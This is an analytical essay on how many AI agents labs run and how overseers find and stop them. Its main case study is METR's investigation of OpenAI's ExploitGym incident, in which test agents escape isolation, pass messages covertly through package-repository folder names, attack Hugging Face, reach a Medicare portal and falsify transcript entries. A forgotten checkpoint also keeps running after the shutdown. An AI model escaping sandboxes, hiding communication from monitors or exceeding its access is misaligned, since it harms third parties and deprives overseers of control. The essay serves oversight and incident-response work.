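If the 30,000 agents made the 1 billion decisions and ran throughout August, each made an average of about 45 decisions per hour, or one every 80 seconds. August has 744 hours, so the agents would have run for a total of 22.3 million hours.

Forty-five decisions an hour is slow for a busy agent. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model generated for a median of 5.7 seconds at a time, and generation took 41% of the time that agents spent working. As a rough estimate, a working agent would therefore make a decision every 14 seconds. At that pace, 45 decisions take about 10 minutes, and the agent spends the other 50 minutes of the hour waiting.

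A later Anthropic study of its own workforce makes this believable. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the study found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. That leaves 12 minutes of work per hour, close to the 10 minutes implied by the number of decisions. So the 30,000 probably includes many agents that were open but waiting. However, some could have been waiting for long experiments instead of people, and a "decision" might not be the same as the steps that Zhu and colleagues measured.

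By the same calculation, 30,000 is very unlikely to have been the total for the month. If only 30,000 agents had run in all of August, each would have made about 33,000 decisions, which at 14 seconds per decision would have taken 130 hours of continuous work.

As a test of the exact number, though, the check is weak:

| Agents running at once | Decisions per agent per hour | Average time between decisions |
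|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 134 | 27 seconds |
| 30,000 | 45 | 80 seconds |
| 100,000 | 13 | 4.5 minutes |

Any of these rates could be right for some mix of busy and waiting agents. The calculation would reveal a 50-fold error, but probably not a threefold one.

The number of agents started during August is a separate figure that depends on how long they ran. By Little's law, if the average agent was open for 8.2 hours, the average session length that Zhu and colleagues recorded, about 2.7 million started that month. If the average was half an hour, about 45 million did.

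### What the 30,000 leaves out

Calling one platform the "most-used" implies that there are others, and the published figure doesn't include the agents on them.

It is also unclear whether the count includes sub-agents. Sumner's project to translate Bun peaked at 64 agents in four workflows under one engineer. A platform could record that as 64 agents, four agents or one agent. If a typical main agent had one sub-agent running and the platform counted only main agents, the true number would be 60,000.

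Infobae reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact review system flags between one and two cases in every 1,000. If a "case" is a transcript, 100,000 flags a week imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. But 30,000 agents running for a week make only about 5 million agent-hours, so each transcript would cover three to six minutes of one agent's time. Short-lived sub-agents and supporting tasks could produce that many transcripts, but long sessions wouldn't. Alternatively, the system may also review agents on other platforms, or the rate may not be measured per transcript.

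Training runs are perhaps the largest possible omission. An agent attempting tasks during reinforcement learning or taking a test is not doing "research and engineering work" in the ordinary sense. The earlier example of a training run on 640 chips had 16,000 requests in progress at once, so two such runs could match Anthropic's published number.

Anthropic has also measured its internal agents' work in hours. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. If employees work 40 hours a week, that is 240 agent-hours per employee in a 168-hour week, or an average of about 1.4 agents per employee running at any given time.

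Both this measure and the 30,000 could be accurate, but nobody can add or compare them without knowing how each is defined, including whether an agent-hour includes waiting. If it does, Anthropic would need about 21,000 employees to account for 30,000 interactive agents. If an agent-hour covers only the 20% of session time when agents aren't waiting for a person, each employee has about seven sessions open, and 4,200 employees would be enough. Any remaining agents would be autonomous ones, which the six-to-one ratio excludes.

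Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic will publish its new measures regularly. In November, its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He didn't say whether the report would include an updated number of agents.

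Outside checks may become possible, because Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access to data comparable to what its employees get. The evaluators could ask for a list of all Anthropic's agent platforms and compare it with the scheduler's record of chips in use. But readers might not learn the result. When the nonprofit METR reviewed the speed of Anthropic's research in November, McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the report.

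### Finding the agents in OpenAI's July incident

Agents that are taking tests can do serious damage. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws, when some of the agents escaped their isolated environments. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later invited METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives three very different numbers of agents:

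| Agents | Number | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Launched in the ExploitGym experiments | Tens of thousands | OpenAI's records of the experiments |
| Used an unsanctioned message board | About 1,200 | A text search of transcripts |
| Joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | Analysis of what those agents did |

Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they could all install software from the same internal package repository. They discovered that they could leave one another messages there in folder names. OpenAI had no list of the agents using this message board because it had never meant to set up a message board.

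To find the agents that had used the board, OpenAI searched ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to July 13 for the board's address, using the name of the storage area followed by "zz". Agents put those letters at the start of their messages. The search matched 1,074 transcripts from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells to the public.

In an earlier search, OpenAI had found about 285 transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. METR worked with these during its first two visits to OpenAI. METR raised concerns about completeness, and OpenAI provided the 1,196 transcripts from the message-board search for a third visit. An investigator who had stopped after two visits might have thought that a few hundred agents were involved.

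METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in total, so roughly 100 of the original 285 must have been missing from the larger, later set. Some of the agents in those transcripts may have mentioned Hugging Face for innocent reasons. Others may have helped with the intrusion without using the main board, since agents also communicated elsewhere. An investigator would therefore want to search separately for users of a message board and for participants in an attack.

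A text search can also miss agents, because one that ran another agent's script might have reached the board without the address appearing in its own transcript. The search covered only two models, and METR can't rule out that others were responsible for a small part of the activity.

Agents had also started another board about five hours before the main one, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized communication through the package repository. An agent that used only one of the other channels could be missing from the count of 1,200.

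METR couldn't count agents directly from the board's contents. The storage area held about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz". Most of those were fragments of larger files, and METR reassembled them into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

Names weren't reliable either, because the agents chose their own. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of a project, and learned only on its third visit that it referred to an agent. Two agents had names that began that way, and the later one had taken over work from the earlier one.

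The figure of 700 required more judgment than the figure of 1,200, because someone had to decide what each agent was doing. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for a few people to read in six days, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. METR describes these agents as "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time.

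### Missing activity and missing times

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because a container had reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, but any messages it had posted stayed on the board.

Say an agent posts messages at 2:00, 2:10 and 2:20, and its container then resets to its state at 2:05. The transcript contains only the first message, and the agent doesn't remember the other two. An investigator with only the transcript would have no reason to suspect anything was missing. METR could notice such gaps because it had a second record, the board, to compare with the transcripts.

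Some transcripts also ended too soon, though METR doesn't know how many, so it's hard to tell when an agent stopped. Many agents seem to have stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR couldn't find out why. Either the runs ended and the number of active agents fell, or only the recording ended and some agents carried on without leaving a transcript. The number of messages about Hugging Face had fallen sharply by that morning, so many of the agents probably did stop.

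Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but the individual actions inside it had no timestamps. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available. The start and end times are enough to count how many agents were open at a given time, using the same running total as for a request log. To count how many were attacking Hugging Face at that time, an investigator needs to know when each one started and stopped attacking, because an agent could be open for two days and attack for only three hours.

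METR therefore estimated when each action took place. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls so that METR could check the method. The estimates let METR follow the attack as it grew. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it.

A check against 20 tool calls would probably catch a method that was always an hour off, but not one that was badly wrong in 1% of cases. METR found one event that seemed to predate the board, and suggests a bad timestamp as one possible explanation. Such errors matter little for a chart of hourly activity but a lot for working out which of two agents acted first.

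Roughly 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsified entries, so investigators can't assume that every action in a transcript took place as written.

### METR's test of completeness

To estimate how much was missing, METR compared the board with the transcripts:

1. It took a random sample of 100 messages sent between July 7 and July 13, leaving out files.
2. For each message, it looked through the transcripts for the action that had posted it.
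3. It used the results to estimate how much of the board's activity came from agents in its dataset, and how much of that activity the transcripts contained.

METR concluded that agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But because many transcripts had gaps, it believed its dataset contained only slightly over 90% of that activity.

The two figures can differ. Suppose agents in the dataset posted 98 of the 100 messages, but their transcripts were missing the posting of six of those messages. The agents in the dataset would then account for 98% of the messages, while the transcripts would contain 92%.

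Comparing the transcripts with the board is a good test because the two records fail in different ways. A container reset damages the transcript but not the board. Without the board, METR could only have checked the transcripts against one another, and would have missed any agent that had no transcript.

However, a sample of 100 messages is small. If investigators find 92 of them, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from about 85% to 96%. Even if they find all 100, as many as 3% of all messages could still have come from unknown agents.

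The test also measures the share of messages, which can be very different from the share of agents. The board's 63,000 messages work out at about 52 for each of the 1,200 known agents. Suppose instead that the known agents wrote 62,400 of them, and another 300 agents that nobody had found wrote two each:

| | Known agents | Unknown agents | Unknown share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 62,400 | 600 | 1% |
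| Agents | 1,200 | 300 | 20% |

A random sample of 100 messages would have a 38% chance of containing none from the unknown agents. Investigators could correctly conclude that they knew which agents had written about 99% of the messages, yet still be missing a fifth of the agents.

The test couldn't cover agents that only read the board, because they left no messages to sample. Some of them might have used what they read to attack Hugging Face. The text search could still find them if their commands included the board's address, but the test doesn't show how often it did. The package repository's own log might have recorded who read each folder, but many workloads shared one credential, so the readers would have been hard to tell apart.

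An investigator could estimate how many agents the search missed by sampling agents instead of messages. Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents and 1,200 matched the search. The investigator could check the transcripts of a random 1,000 of the other 28,800 for any sign of the board. If none of the 1,000 had used it, the search had probably missed fewer than about 90 agents.

Cost is the obstacle to examining more transcripts in the same depth. METR used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided for free, to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. At that rate, another 1,000 would cost about $300,000. Checking for one specific behavior could cost much less, but the check would still fail on transcripts where the relevant part had been lost.

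None of this casts much doubt on METR's main findings about how the agents behaved, since METR was most likely to have data on the most active agents. It matters more to anyone who wants to be sure they have found every agent. METR also studied only a short period. OpenAI's agents had used improvised message boards since May and continued to attack OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but METR's figures don't cover either.

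### Warnings before the attack

Many of the relevant records existed before anyone at OpenAI connected them. OpenAI describes four occasions on which its staff or monitoring systems noticed something:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
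| June 27 | A security tool detected a scan of the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed a crash of the package repository, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control | OpenAI took the repository offline and blocked some routes into it, then resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
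| July 19 | OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its systems | It linked the activity to Hugging Face and began containment on July 20 |

The responders on June 27 already knew that agents were using the repository as a message board. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't realize that the board existed or how significant it was. Better logs alone might not have helped, because some of OpenAI's staff had the information but the people who needed it did not.

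A count of the agents involved might have prompted responders to act sooner, because hundreds of agents exchanging thousands of notes look like a reason to stop the test, whereas one agent leaving a note in a package repository looks like a curiosity. Responders could have made that count in June by searching the transcripts for the board's address, much as OpenAI later did for METR. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

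The attack on Hugging Face's production systems began on July 11, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until July 19, eight days after the attack began.

The agents in the test ran without the automatic review that OpenAI uses for its products, and OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. Coverage can therefore be very good in one part of a company and poor in another. Anthropic's 100% figure is likewise for one platform and doesn't cover the company's tests and training runs.

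### Stopping every copy

Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model. OpenAI told METR that after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted this model and restricted researchers' access to it. Encryption keeps anyone without the key from loading the model.

The shutdown seems to have been less complete than OpenAI first thought. All workloads using that family of models had reportedly stopped by July 23, but on July 29 OpenAI reportedly found one more checkpoint, which was receiving little traffic.

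People who judge a shutdown by traffic could easily miss a checkpoint that is still running. Suppose a family of models handles 100,000 requests an hour, and one forgotten checkpoint handles ten of them. When everything else stops, traffic falls by 99.99%, and on most charts the remainder looks like zero. A list of every checkpoint loaded on any chip would show the forgotten one as clearly as the busiest. But to make such a list, the developer has to know which checkpoints belong to the family, including experimental versions with unrelated names.

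A checkpoint that receives few requests may still be harmful. Ten requests an hour would be enough to keep a slow agent working, and the checkpoint could serve far more if other agents switched to it.

GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, or around 35 of the 700, but it was also a public product. OpenAI couldn't have stopped every instance without cutting off customers who had nothing to do with the incident. A count by model wouldn't have been enough, because OpenAI needed to stop Sol in the cyber tests and leave it running elsewhere.

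OpenAI plans to build tools that can halt workloads by type, which would make this sort of selective shutdown easier. The tools will depend on accurate labels. If a researcher starts a cyber test under the label "data processing", a command to halt all cyber tests won't stop it, and the tool may still report success.

A developer could test such a tool with a drill. One team would start 200 harmless agents across the company, some under misleading labels, and another team would try to stop them all. If 184 stopped, the tool's coverage in the drill would be 92%, and the developer could examine why the other 16 kept running. The result would be more convincing than a count of the workloads the tool itself had found.

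### The Medicare portal

OpenAI also took a long time to discover that some of its agents had gained access in June to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Reuters reported on September 25 that OpenAI's review of its logs had gone on for months.

The search that found the Hugging Face agents wouldn't necessarily have found these. It was limited to use of one message board in one week of July, and an agent that visited a government website in June might never have used that board. METR's investigation didn't cover whether agents had used the board to attack targets other than Hugging Face. To find an unknown incident, reviewers have to look for unusual behavior in general, which takes much longer than searching for a known address and produces more false alarms.

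Reading 30,000 transcripts closely would cost about $9 million at roughly $300 per transcript, the cost of METR's analysis. Most reviewers would start with a cheap search and examine only the matches, as OpenAI did, and then widen the search as they learned what to look for.

A slow review also works only if the logs still exist. Under a 30-day retention period, the record of a session on June 15 would disappear on July 15, four days before OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to discover the Hugging Face attack. A developer can extend the period once it knows about an incident, but that doesn't restore deleted records. There is a good case for keeping internal agents' transcripts for at least a year, since they contain no customer's private conversations.
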